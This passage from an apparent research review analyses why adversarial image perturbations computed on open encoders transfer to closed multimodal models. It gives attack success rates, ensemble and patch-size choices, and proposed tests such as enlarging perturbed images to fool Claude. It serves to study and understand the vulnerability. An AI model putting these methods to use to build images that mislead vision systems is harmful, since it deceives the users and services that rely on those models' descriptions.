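This is strong evidence that visible structure depends on how the attacker searches, since the same encoder and goal can yield either noise or a picture. But the sum over resolutions cannot be the whole source of the structure, because it contains no information about Cambridge. It favours smooth patterns, and the encoders determine that these depict college buildings rather than clouds.

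### Turtles and cannons

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried such perturbations on four commercial models from 2024. They used open CLIP models to alter a photograph of a sea turtle towards the text "a cannon", then asked each commercial model what it saw. At a perturbation budget of 20, all four still reported a turtle. At 30, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 reported a cannon, which Claude 3 described as lying under water. Gemini Advanced reported a turtle up to a budget of 40, and at 70 it described a cannon being fired by a turtle in a red jacket.

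In a second example, they altered a photograph of the physicist Stephen Hawking towards a frame from the music video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". Once the budget reached 30, GPT-4 named the song and Claude 3 described a young blond man singing. Gemini Advanced refused to answer questions about any version of the photograph, including the original.

The replies describing an underwater cannon and a turtle in a jacket fit the planted-content reading, since they combine the source with the added object. By contrast, the source largely disappears from the replies to later attacks at a budget of 16.

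Fort and Lakshminarayanan conclude that writing a perturbation at several resolutions helps it transfer. Their examples make this plausible, but they come from two photographs, and the paper gives no success rate and no comparison with ordinary perturbations at the same budgets. The budgets are also large, since at 100 each pixel value can change by 39 per cent of the full range, and a person might well see the cannon too. AttackVLM's perturbations towards a text had transferred poorly at a budget of 8, so without a comparison at equal budgets we can't tell whether the sum over resolutions made the difference or the larger budget was enough.

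### A robust-looking model that was not robust

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used several resolutions for defence as well. Their classifier receives each picture at four resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and combines predictions from several layers using a rule that limits any single layer's influence. Attacks on it tended to produce recognisable pictures of the target class. The classifier also seemed hard to fool, which they took as support for their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis.

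Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that most of the defence's apparent robustness came from weak attacks. Its randomness and its rule for combining layers made the gradients unhelpful to an attacker (gradient masking). They computed perturbations on a version of the model that averaged the layers instead. They also averaged the gradients over many random runs and took more steps. At a budget of 8, the defended model's accuracy under attack fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes).

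These are corrected figures. An earlier version of the evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, overstated the break because a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the corrected version includes results from a second team that had tested the defence independently.

Some of the successful perturbations were clearly interpretable, such as one that made a cat look like a dog, but others were not. An attack on this classifier can therefore succeed without recognisable structure. This finding does not directly apply to commercial models, because Zhang and colleagues had full access to the network and transferred perturbations only from a slightly modified copy of it. But it shows that a model can produce recognisable perturbations under one attack and be easy to fool with another. Zhang and colleagues still consider using several resolutions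 promising for visualising what models have learned and for making perturbations that transfer.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The scrambling test suggested at the outset could start from a set of M-Attack-V2 perturbations, $\delta$. For each one, a new search would look for a partner, $\delta'$, that satisfies

$$|\mathcal{F}\delta'| \approx |\mathcal{F}\delta|, \qquad S(\delta') \approx S(\delta), \qquad |\delta'_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

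Here $\mathcal{F}$ splits a perturbation into waves, so the first condition gives both perturbations the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns. $S$ is the similarity to the target, measured on the surrogates. Researchers would have to average $S$ over many random crops and check it again after JPEG compression, because similarity for a single view predicts transfer poorly.

Moving the waves of $\delta$ to random positions would destroy the owl and preserve the mixture, but it would also destroy the similarity, which the search would then have to restore without redrawing the owl. The search could penalise any match with the outlines in the target photograph, at any position or size. This penalty should compare pixels directly, because using another encoder might also remove the unrecognisable features under investigation. People would then try to identify the target in each amplified perturbation,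 and the researchers would discard any partner in which someone recognised it.

Two more perturbations would complete the comparison: the one-eighth copy of the owl photograph, with its waves adjusted to the same strengths but no optimisation, and the scrambled perturbation before the search restores its similarity. The predictions below treat each interpretation as if it were entirely correct.

| Perturbation | Recognisable owl | Similarity on the surrogates | Planted-content reading | Shared-sensitivity reading |
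|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | Yes | High | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Unrecognisable partner | No | High | Fails | Succeeds |
| Faint copy of the owl | Yes | Probably low | Succeeds | Fails |
| Scrambled perturbation | No | Low | Fails | Fails |

GPT-6 Astra would suit the test because M-Attack-V2 succeeds against it on roughly 60 per cent of images, which leaves room for the rate to rise or fall. On Grok 4.7, where almost every attack works, a moderate loss of effectiveness could go unnoticed. With 400 pairs of images, a fall from 60 to 50 per cent would be nearly three times the typical chance variation.

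If the unrecognisable partners succeeded half as often as the originals, visible structure would account for a substantial part of the transfer but not all of it. If the search found no such partners because the similarity rose only when an owl reappeared, that would be evidence that the surrogates depend on shapes people can recognise, but it wouldn't show what the closed model uses.

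## Which encoders share the vulnerability

Researchers can learn about a closed model's encoder by changing the surrogates used to make the perturbations and checking whether the perturbations still work. If perturbations made with a particular surrogate work well on the closed model, the two models probably have something in common. They may have learned the same things about how owls look, or they may simply derive from the same earlier model or divide images in the same way.

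### Surrogates trained without captions

Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with two surrogate encoders at a time instead of the usual four. The encoders in each pair had the same patch size. One pair were DINOv2 encoders, which learned from images alone, and the other three pairs were CLIP encoders. The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 images, at a budget of 16 and a threshold of 0.3.

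| Surrogates | Patch size | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 14 | 91 | 81 | 5 |
| Two CLIP encoders | 14 | 94 | 92 | 6 |
| Two CLIP encoders | 16 | 96 | 91 | 16 |
| Two CLIP encoders | 32 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The DINOv2 pair's success on GPT-4o is strong evidence that transfer doesn't require a surrogate trained on captions. This success doesn't depend on a lenient judge, since 84 per cent of GPT-4o's replies contained at least one of the target's keywords and 57 per cent contained at least half. CLIP played a small part, because M-Attack-V2 uses a CLIP encoder to choose the auxiliary target photographs, but the gradients that shaped the perturbation came only from DINOv2.

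The DINOv2 pair's results were close to those of the CLIP pair with the same patch size on all three commercial models. The largest gap, 11 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, is somewhat more than chance usually produces with 100 images, so training on captions may help a little there. Both pairs failed almost completely on Claude 3.7, so DINOv2's failure there is not evidence that the model relies on features that can be learned only from captions.

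### Why patch size matters for Claude

The CLIP pairs with patch sizes 16 and 32 offer a close to controlled comparison of patch size. Each pair has one encoder from OpenAI and one trained on the LAION web collection, and all four encoders are "base" size. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered success by 17 points on GPT-4o and 32 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised it by 54 points on Claude 3.7.

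*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reports the same pattern for the original M-Attack on an earlier Claude model. Li and colleagues removed one of the attack's three CLIP surrogates at a time. Without the only encoder with a patch size of 32, success fell from 26 to 3 per cent on Claude 3.5, but only from 95 to 91 per cent on GPT-4o. Removing the encoder with a patch size of 14 reduced success most on the other models, from 95 to 66 per cent on GPT-4o and from 78 to 39 per cent on Gemini 2.0. That encoder was also the only one trained on LAION, so its patch size may not be the reason.

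Li and colleagues infer that Claude responds to consistent overall structure, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini respond more to detail. They report that using BLIP-2, an open multimodal model, instead of a second CLIP encoder raised success on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but lowered it on Claude 3.5 from 17 to 4 per cent. BLIP-2's encoder has a patch size of 14, so if it replaced the patch-32 encoder, that change alone would explain the loss on Claude.

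It is unlikely that Claude behaves this way because its encoder cuts pictures into squares of about 32 pixels and the perturbation exploits the exact position of their borders. M-Attack crops the image during its search, so a perturbation that needed one exact alignment would score badly.

The scale of the patterns is a better candidate explanation. The amplified perturbations suggested that a surrogate with a patch size of 32 favours broad patterns, and Claude 3.7 may respond mainly to those. JPEG compression did not lower M-Attack-V2's success on Claude 3.7, which is consistent with fine detail contributing nothing. However, mild purification did lower it, so the patterns that work on Claude 3.7 are not robust to every treatment.

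Enlarging a perturbed image could test whether Claude's preference for broad patterns comes from dividing images into large patches. An attacker could compute a perturbation on encoders with a patch size of 14, then enlarge the altered photograph from 224 to 512 pixels a side before sending it, so that each 14-pixel patch spans 32 pixels. If Claude divides images into large patches without resizing them first, the enlarged photograph should fool it far more often. If the service first resizes every image to a standard size, or if the model relies on shapes that are broad relative to the whole image, enlargement should make little difference.

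### Mixed surrogates

Zhao and colleagues also added two more encoders to the patch-32 CLIP pair and tried six combinations. All six did much better than the pair alone on GPT-4o (97 to 99 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (90 to 97 per cent). On Claude 3.7, the extra encoders gave no clear benefit, with results of 59 to 73 per cent compared with 70 for the pair alone.

Three of the combinations included a DINOv2 encoder. They did almost as well as the all-CLIP combinations on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and slightly worse on Claude 3.7. An attacker can therefore replace a CLIP encoder with one trained without captions with little loss of effectiveness, provided the ensemble still covers the right patch sizes.

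Adding different kinds of encoder helped more clearly on newer models. Zhao and colleagues extended their standard CLIP ensemble with a DINOv2 encoder and InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal model. This raised M-Attack-V2's success rate from 60 to 73 per cent on GPT-6 Astra, from 61 to 75 on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76 to 83 on GPT-6 Luna. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the CLIP ensemble already succeeded on at least 95 per cent of images, so there was almost no room for improvement.

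The gain could come from features that the GPT-6 models share with these encoders but not with CLIP, or simply from using six surrogates instead of four. Another run used the same two additions with only three CLIP encoders. It scored 74 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 81 on GPT-6 Luna, but only 62 on GPT-6.1 Sol, almost back to the result without the additions. With 100 images, that drop may be partly due to chance. Adding two more CLIP encoders instead would show how much of the gain comes from the number of encoders, and adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B separately would show which of them helps.

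### Transfer between open encoders

Commercial models return only text, so Zhao and colleagues also measured transfer among ten open encoders: six CLIP encoders, three DINOv2 encoders and the one in BLIP-2. They computed perturbations for 1,000 images on each encoder in turn, without averaging over crops or using auxiliary targets, and tested the altered images on the other nine. The published figure for each pair of encoders appears to be the average cosine similarity between the receiving encoder's embeddings of the altered image and the target.

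Perturbations computed on DINOv2 reached similarities of 0.21 to 0.45 on CLIP encoders, while those computed on CLIP reached 0.09 to 0.27 on DINOv2 encoders. This asymmetry suggests that CLIP responds to most of the features DINOv2 has learned, but DINOv2 does not respond to many of the features CLIP has learned from captions.

But the figures omit the baseline similarity between the target and the unaltered source. The similarity between unrelated photographs differs across encoders. CLIP's image embeddings occupy a fairly narrow region of the embedding space, so even photographs of a harbour and an owl have a clearly positive similarity. If the average for unrelated photographs were 0.2 in CLIP and 0 in DINOv2, much of the similarity that looks like transfer to CLIP would have existed before the attack.

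Comparing different surrogates on the same receiving encoder largely avoids this problem because they share a baseline. The next table shows the published similarities averaged by family, excluding BLIP-2.

| Perturbation computed on | Similarity on other CLIP encoders | Similarity on other DINOv2 encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Surrogates from the receiver's own family do better, by 0.12 on CLIP and 0.18 on DINOv2. DINOv2 perturbations score higher on CLIP (0.32) than CLIP perturbations do on DINOv2 (0.17), but this asymmetry could come entirely from the baselines. If the baselines were 0.2 for CLIP and 0 for DINOv2, for example, DINOv2 perturbations would have added 0.12 on CLIP and CLIP perturbations would have added 0.17 on DINOv2, which reverses the asymmetry.

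The published figures show some transfer between the CLIP and DINOv2 families. Assuming that no surrogate's perturbations made images less similar to their targets, each receiver's baseline similarity is at most the lowest figure reported for it. That figure is 0.10 for the smallest DINOv2 encoder, and one CLIP encoder's perturbations reached 0.27 on it, a gain of at least 0.17. Perturbations from the smallest DINOv2 encoder reached 0.45 on a CLIP encoder whose lowest figure was 0.34, a gain of at least 0.11. Encoders trained with and without captions therefore share some of the features that these attacks use.

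Perturbations don't necessarily transfer well between encoders trained the same way. Perturbations from the largest DINOv2 encoder scored only 0.12 on the smallest one, less than half the score of those from the best CLIP surrogate.

Patch size also affects transfer, mainly in one direction. OpenAI's patch-32 encoder gave a similarity of 0.58 for perturbations computed on the LAION patch-32 encoder, but only 0.34 to 0.39 for those from the four CLIP encoders with smaller patches. One of those four was OpenAI's own patch-16 encoder, so for the patch-32 encoder, sharing a patch size with the surrogate mattered more than sharing its training data.

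The source encoder's patch size mattered much less when the target encoder had a patch size of 16. Perturbations from patch-32 encoders reached 0.53 to 0.61 on these targets, at least as high as the 0.53 and 0.57 that the two patch-16 encoders achieved on each other. Presumably an encoder with small patches can still pick up a broad pattern, while one with large patches may discard fine detail. This fits the failure of patch-14 and patch-16 surrogates on Claude 3.7, and is compatible with the patch-32 pair's 79 per cent on GPT-4o, which was lower than the other pairs' results but far from a failure.

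Sharing a patch size gave no such advantage across the two families. CLIP encoders with a patch size of 14 did no better on DINOv2, which has the same patch size, than CLIP encoders with larger patches.

### One pattern for many encoders

*X-Transfer Attacks* tests how far sharing goes within the CLIP family, because its universal perturbations have to work on encoders that played no part in computing them. The untargeted version minimises the average similarity between each photograph and its altered copy:

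$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } j.$$

Here $x$ ranges over a large collection of photographs, and $\varepsilon$ is 12. Calculating gradients on dozens of encoders at every step would be expensive, so Huang and colleagues choose a few from a larger pool each time. They give encoder $i$ the score

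$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that the attack is trying to reduce on that encoder, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has used it, and $n$ is the total number of selections so far. The first term favours encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled, and the second favours encoders that the search has neglected. The attack updates the pattern using the encoders with the highest scores: 4 from a pool of 16, 8 from a pool of 32 or 16 from a pool of 64. The choice of scoring rule turned out to matter less than the size of the pool, and the attack can work with as few as one encoder per step.

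The pool of 16 encoders contains equal numbers of ResNets, ConvNeXts and two sizes of vision transformer. ResNets and ConvNeXts are convolutional networks, which don't cut a picture into large squares. A pattern that fools the whole pool can't depend on one patch size, so patch grids explain at most part of the transfer between CLIP encoders.

Huang and colleagues also found that the patterns disrupt captions and answers from open multimodal models built on such encoders. But every surrogate in the pool was trained to match images to captions, mostly from the web. The attack is also untargeted in its main form, and general disruption transfers more easily than an attack that makes a model report a specific object, such as an owl. Its success shows that the CLIP family shares weaknesses, but doesn't establish that encoders trained in other ways have them too.

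### The common-descent objection

It is unsurprising that perturbations made against CLIP transfer to commercial models if most of those models' encoders started from published CLIP weights, or were trained in nearly the same way on many of the same web images. Open multimodal models make this shared origin or training plausible. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe CLIP as the typical choice of encoder and find that adversarial perturbations harm the models mainly through the encoder.

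The encoders of open models are public, so researchers can check how much a shared encoder matters. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 at a budget of 8. They counted an attack as successful when a judge model classified the resulting caption as no longer fitting the original picture.

The success rate was 99.8 per cent on OpenFlamingo, which uses the same encoder, and between 33 and 41 per cent on four models with other encoders (BLIP-2, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL). This difference is consistent with the idea that models inherit the vulnerability from a shared encoder.

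The attack succeeded on only 55 per cent of images against LLaVA-1.5, even though that model's encoder is also a CLIP ViT-L/14. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of the encoder adapted to images 336 pixels wide, whereas the standard version takes 224. Enlarging an image from 224 to 336 pixels moves the borders between the squares the encoder divides it into and changes how much of the image each square covers. The different input size may therefore have removed much of the attack's advantage.

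OpenFlamingo may also be a generally weak model. In a separate test of sorting small pictures into ten classes, it got 54 per cent of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 7 per cent for LLaVA. The benefit of a related encoder was hard to see in that test, where the attack's success rate was 65 per cent on LLaVA, 67 per cent on InternVL3 and 84 per cent on BLIP-2.

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) report a small comparison that suggests encoders share the vulnerability because they have a common origin. Their attack succeeded in 82 per cent of cases with CLIP ViT-L/14, 52 per cent with EVA-CLIP, 45 per cent with SigLIP and 39 per cent with InternViT. They call the test preliminary, and the encoders differ in size as well as training. EVA-CLIP and SigLIP also learned from captions, so the decline in success rates doesn't separate encoders trained with text from those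 trained without it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much models overlap in the parts of a picture they weight most heavily. They marked the most heavily weighted fifth of the picture for each model, then divided the area marked for both models by the area marked for either. The result was 0.16 for SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14, and 0.11 for LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14. Marking a random fifth of the picture for each model would give about 0.11.

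Attention maps of this kind seem to be a poor guide to whether two models share a vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues see this disagreement between maps as a reason for poor transfer. But LLaVA's maps matched those of CLIP ViT-L/14 no better than chance, even though the two models have nearly the same encoder, and the attack still worked on more than half of the images.

A more direct measure of similarity would compare the embeddings themselves. For another purpose, Malik and colleagues fit one linear map that converts an encoder's output into CLIP's, then test how well the converted embeddings work. Researchers could fit such maps between all ten encoders in Zhao and colleagues' comparison and check whether the quality of the fit predicts transfer between encoders with the same patch size. A strong relationship would suggest that the perturbations act on what the encoders represent in common.

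### Which results each account explains

Li and colleagues built their ensemble on the hypothesis that models share certain semantics, which carry over to unknown models. On this account, encoders converge on the same visual features because those features are useful for almost any image task. The best support for this hypothesis comes from the DINOv2 pair's results on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and from transfer in both directions between CLIP and DINOv2. Convergence alone doesn't explain why the same pair fails on Claude 3.7, or why perturbations transfer so much better between closely related open encoders.

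Common descent explains the advantage of related encoders, and it would explain much of the success of CLIP-only attacks. It explains the GPT-4o results less well, because surrogates trained without captions did about as well as CLIP on that model. Defenders of this account can reply that GPT-4o might contain an encoder trained like DINOv2, since some open models combine several encoders. They can also reply that DINOv2's training images came from the web too, so shared data could produce shared features without any general tendency to converge.

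Researchers could test, without help from any company, whether perturbations transfer because the encoders' training data overlap. They would train two encoders of the same design on collections of photographs that don't overlap, one with captions and one without, then train two more on the same collection. If perturbations transferred about equally well within both pairs, overlapping data would not be the cause.

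Low-level processing best explains the results on Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and the difficulty of moving from small squares to large ones. It can't explain targeted transfer on its own, because a grid of squares holds no information about owls. The surrogate and the closed model must also associate at least roughly the same patterns with owls.

The most likely explanation combines all three. CLIP, DINOv2 and at least some commercial models respond to some of the same features of objects, and a perturbation can exploit those features only if it presents them at a scale the receiving encoder can use. Closely related encoders share additional features, which makes transfer between them easier. The shared features need not be ones that people use.

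### What undisclosed encoders leave open

Because companies keep their encoders secret, a closed model's behaviour usually has several possible explanations. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in much the same way to all four surrogate pairs. Their encoders might be closely related, or they might be unrelated but both process images in small square patches.

The pair comparison also covers only models from 2024 and 2025, and M-Attack has since become much more successful on Claude models. Anthropic may have adopted an encoder with smaller patches, enlarged small images before encoding them, or trained on data more like CLIP's. Running the four pairs on Claude Sonnet 5.5 would narrow down the cause. If both patch-14 pairs now succeed, scale was probably the barrier. If only the CLIP pair succeeds, the newer encoder has more in common with CLIP specifically.

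## What human observers see and miss

Two encoders can share a feature that people never use, so only experiments with people can show whether the features behind these attacks are humanlike. In the studies of perturbations aimed at commercial models, researchers asked people only whether an image had been altered. Experiments that come closer to testing recognition instead used perturbations and patterns computed on image classifiers.

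### Noticing a change

Zhao and colleagues ran two user studies. In one, participants viewed 25 original images and 25 M-Attack-V2 images in random order and labelled each as clean or perturbed. At a budget of 16, they correctly labelled 42 per cent of the perturbed images and 98 per cent of the originals. At a budget of 8, the figures were 27 and 93 per cent.

These figures make the perturbations look harder to see than they are, because participants rarely answered "perturbed" at all. Signal detection theory offers a standard way to separate people's sensitivity from their reluctance to give an answer. With $H$ for the share of altered images that people flag, $F$ for the share of clean images that they flag by mistake, and $z$ for the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, sensitivity is

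$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

This gives a sensitivity of about 1.85 at a budget of 16 and 0.88 at a budget of 8. If the usual assumptions about noise hold, people with these sensitivities could pick the altered image out of a pair about 90 and 73 per cent of the time, respectively.

In the other study, ten participants each viewed 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks at a budget of 16. Zhao and colleagues told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. Participants picked 84 per cent of the AnyAttack images, 54 per cent of the SSA-CWA images, 32 per cent of the M-Attack-V2 images and 30 per cent of the M-Attack images. Because participants had to pick half the images, these figures had to average 50 per cent, so they rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates. AnyAttack's changes are slightly smaller than SSA-CWA's, yet participants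 picked its images far more often, perhaps because of its template-like pattern.

Noticing a change is different from recognising the target. An observer may spot grain in the sky above the harbour without connecting it to an owl, or may notice nothing and still lean towards "owl" if forced to choose between two wrong answers. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people with bird photographs at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, but it too tested only whether people could tell that an image was perturbed.

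The detection figures still allow a rough comparison between people and models. At a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 made Grok 4.7 describe the target for 98 per cent of images and GPT-6 Astra for 44 per cent. At the same budget, people flagged about one image in four as altered in any way.

### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations that transfer between networks also transfer to people. They computed targeted perturbations on ten convolutional classifiers, each with an extra first layer that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision. The 38 participants saw each photograph for about 65 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

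In the most informative condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", the target class, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, mainly when they answered quickly. If the perturbation had only degraded the image, they would have chosen each answer equally often. The perturbation budget in this condition was 40, well above the usual 16.

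When the correct answer was available, Elsayed and colleagues used a budget of 32 and compared each perturbation with an upside-down copy. Most participants made more mistakes with the upright version, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and puts the average increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect on networks was much larger. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations fooled two classifiers outside the ensemble on 57 to 89 per cent of images, while the upside-down copies changed the classifiers' answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent.

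The effect on people generally disappeared when they had unlimited time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may correct the first impression. They also allow that other perturbations may fool people even with unlimited time, but an attacker cannot use networks without such connections to find them. Veerabadran and colleagues later found a small effect without a time limit: people made errors on 13.5 per cent of cat and dog images, compared with 8.9 per cent for the control. But at a budget of 32, the perturbation may simply have covered up useful parts of the animal.

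### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16, and no time limit. In their best-controlled experiment, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. If the photograph showed an omelette, one version might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Anyone who always chose the cleaner or the noisier picture would have picked the same version in both kinds of block and scored 50 per cent.

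At a budget of 2, people's choices followed the perturbation on 52 per cent of trials, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network not used to compute the perturbations. Averaged over the four budgets, people followed the perturbation 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The perturbations therefore influence people in the same direction as networks, but the effect is small, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan are right that attacks on classifiers have no comparable effect on people.

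In another of these experiments, people compared a photograph perturbed towards "cat" with the same photograph carrying a left-right mirror image of that perturbation. They favoured the unmirrored version as more cat-like, again by 5 to 7 points. If the perturbation worked by adding a faint but complete cat, both versions should have looked equally cat-like, because a mirrored cat is still a cat. At least part of the effect must therefore depend on how the perturbation lines up with edges and textures already in the photograph.

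Nobody seems to have tried the mirror test on M-Attack. M-Attack crops the photograph and the perturbation together, so its search does not require the perturbation to work apart from the source photograph. If a mirrored perturbation still made commercial models report an owl, the case that the perturbation contains an owl independent of the photograph would be much stronger.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with one based on self-attention, the mechanism that vision transformers use to combine information from different squares. When people compared the two networks' perturbed images directly, they more often chose the self-attention network's version as looking more like the target. Its perturbations contained stronger edges. M-Attack's surrogates are also vision transformers, which is some reason to expect its perturbations to influence people. But when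 the researchers measured each network's influence separately, people followed the perturbation on 52.5 per cent of trials for self-attention and 51.5 per cent for convolution, a difference that could be due to chance.

The images that most strongly influenced a network were only slightly more likely to influence people, with rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.29 across three experiments. People and networks may respond to different parts of the perturbations. Noise may also have lowered the correlations, since a bias of a few points is hard to measure for a single image.

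### Guessing a machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a classifier had given to an adversarial image. Many of their experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that a classifier confidently labels as something like a bagel or a pinwheel. When choosing between the classifier's label and a random alternative, people picked the classifier's 74 per cent of the time. Most of the experiments did not involve faint changes to photographs.

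With 48 labels to choose from, about 90 per cent of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that a participant could count towards that 90 per cent after matching only two of the 48 labels. They calculate that participants matched the classifier on about 10 per cent of images on average, compared with 2 per cent by chance. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

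Agreement also depended on which other labels people could choose from. One pattern that a classifier labelled "volcano" contained a fluorescent orange curve. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other options, which could all share that feature. With such competing labels, people agreed with the classifier on 28.5 per cent of images, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. With random alternatives, they agreed on 49.8 per cent. People could evidently see the curve, but could not use it to pick "volcano" over other labels that fit.

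The result most relevant to transfer comes from 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. Any two networks agreed on more than 90 per cent of these images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10 per cent when the person chose between the networks' label and competing ones. Patterns that networks share are therefore not necessarily patterns that people use to identify the object. The test was somewhat harsh because the researchers chose competing labels that resembled the images, which probably explains why agreement fell below chance. It shows that people preferred another interpretation, but not whether they also saw some resemblance to the networks' label.

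Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture is that people will tend to judge that an altered image resembles the target if the perturbation is visible and transfers well, and if the attacked system recognises ordinary images about as accurately as people do. M-Attack-V2 comes close to meeting these conditions, which makes it a good test case. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher tiny changes spread over every pixel. They noted that the limits of human eyesight could explain such a failure, which would then be weak evidence about how people recognise objects.

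### Where the changes fall

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) took 283 classifiers and 1,000 photographs and searched for the smallest change that altered each classifier's answer. They then compared the location of the change with ClickMe maps, which record the parts of an object that people find useful for recognising it, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. They did not show the altered images to anyone.

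Larger changes were needed to fool more accurate classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the size of the change. But the changes matched the human maps less well as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.53). The average correlation between changes and maps was −0.15 for the most accurate classifier, which labelled 90 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and 0.38 for a classifier with 79 per cent accuracy. Training classifiers to use the parts marked in the human maps improved the match and made the classifiers harder to fool.

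If the trend extends to commercial encoders, better recognition may be making their features less humanlike. However, these attacks were untargeted, and the maps mark the important parts of the source image. A targeted M-Attack perturbation could put a recognisable owl in the empty sky above the harbour and still match the harbour's map poorly.

Where a change falls in an image may also be a poor guide to its effect on people. Linsley and colleagues found that changes computed on vision transformers matched the maps less well than those computed on convolutional networks. But when Veerabadran and colleagues compared the two kinds of network directly, people found the self-attention network's images more like the target than the convolutional network's.

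### Networks trained to resist attacks

The strongest evidence that networks and people can share features comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed to fool it. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations computed on such networks could strongly and precisely change the category that people saw, while those computed on ordinary networks could not. The experiments mainly limited the total size of the change, so a few pixels could change a great deal, which makes the strengths hard to compare with a per-pixel budget of 16. M-Attack's standard surrogates are ordinary CLIP encoders, so this result gives less reason to expect their perturbations to affect people.

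*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal observation about images that had fooled Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier at a perturbation budget of 8. A lecture audience that saw the images and was given a limited set of classes agreed with the target label. Zhou and Firestone's work suggests that the choice of classes may have mattered a great deal.

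Even networks that resist attacks can draw category boundaries differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers gave conflicting labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices on 49 to 51 per cent of trials, whereas the majority choice of other people predicted them on 85 to 87 per cent.

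An average of 50 per cent was inevitable, because exactly one of the two classifiers could match a person's choice on any picture. The informative findings are that no classifier did clearly better than the rest and that people largely agreed with one another. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with people on 67 per cent of trials, whereas two people agreed with each other on 81 per cent. The experiment tested category boundaries rather than sensitivity to weak patterns, because the pictures were not faint perturbations of photographs. As Reznik and colleagues argue, a perturbation can influence both people and networks even if their category boundaries differ.

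### The same pattern with a different weight

A feature can be humanlike in two senses: people may respond to the same kind of pattern, and they may also give it the same weight. Veerabadran and colleagues call the original content of a photograph its predominant signal and the perturbation its subordinate signal. In the running example, let $e_s$ be an observer's evidence for the harbour, $e_t$ the evidence for the owl, and $w$ the weight of the owl evidence relative to the harbour evidence. The observer reports an owl when

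$$w\,e_t > e_s.$$

Two observers could extract $e_t$ from the same outlines and textures but give different answers because their values of $w$ differ. A description of a single image depends on the weight $w$. When people compare two versions of the same harbour, $e_s$ is nearly equal in both and largely cancels, so a small difference in $e_t$ can determine which version they choose. This explains how Veerabadran and colleagues' participants could make few errors when labelling single images, even at a budget of 16, and still show a bias in paired comparisons.

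A commercial model that reports only the owl may therefore detect the same pattern as people but weight it very differently. Zhou and Firestone offer a partial explanation for classifiers, which have to pick a label, whereas people can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. This explanation doesn't apply to commercial models, which answer in sentences and could describe a harbour with a faint owl in it, but in practice mostly stop reporting the source image.

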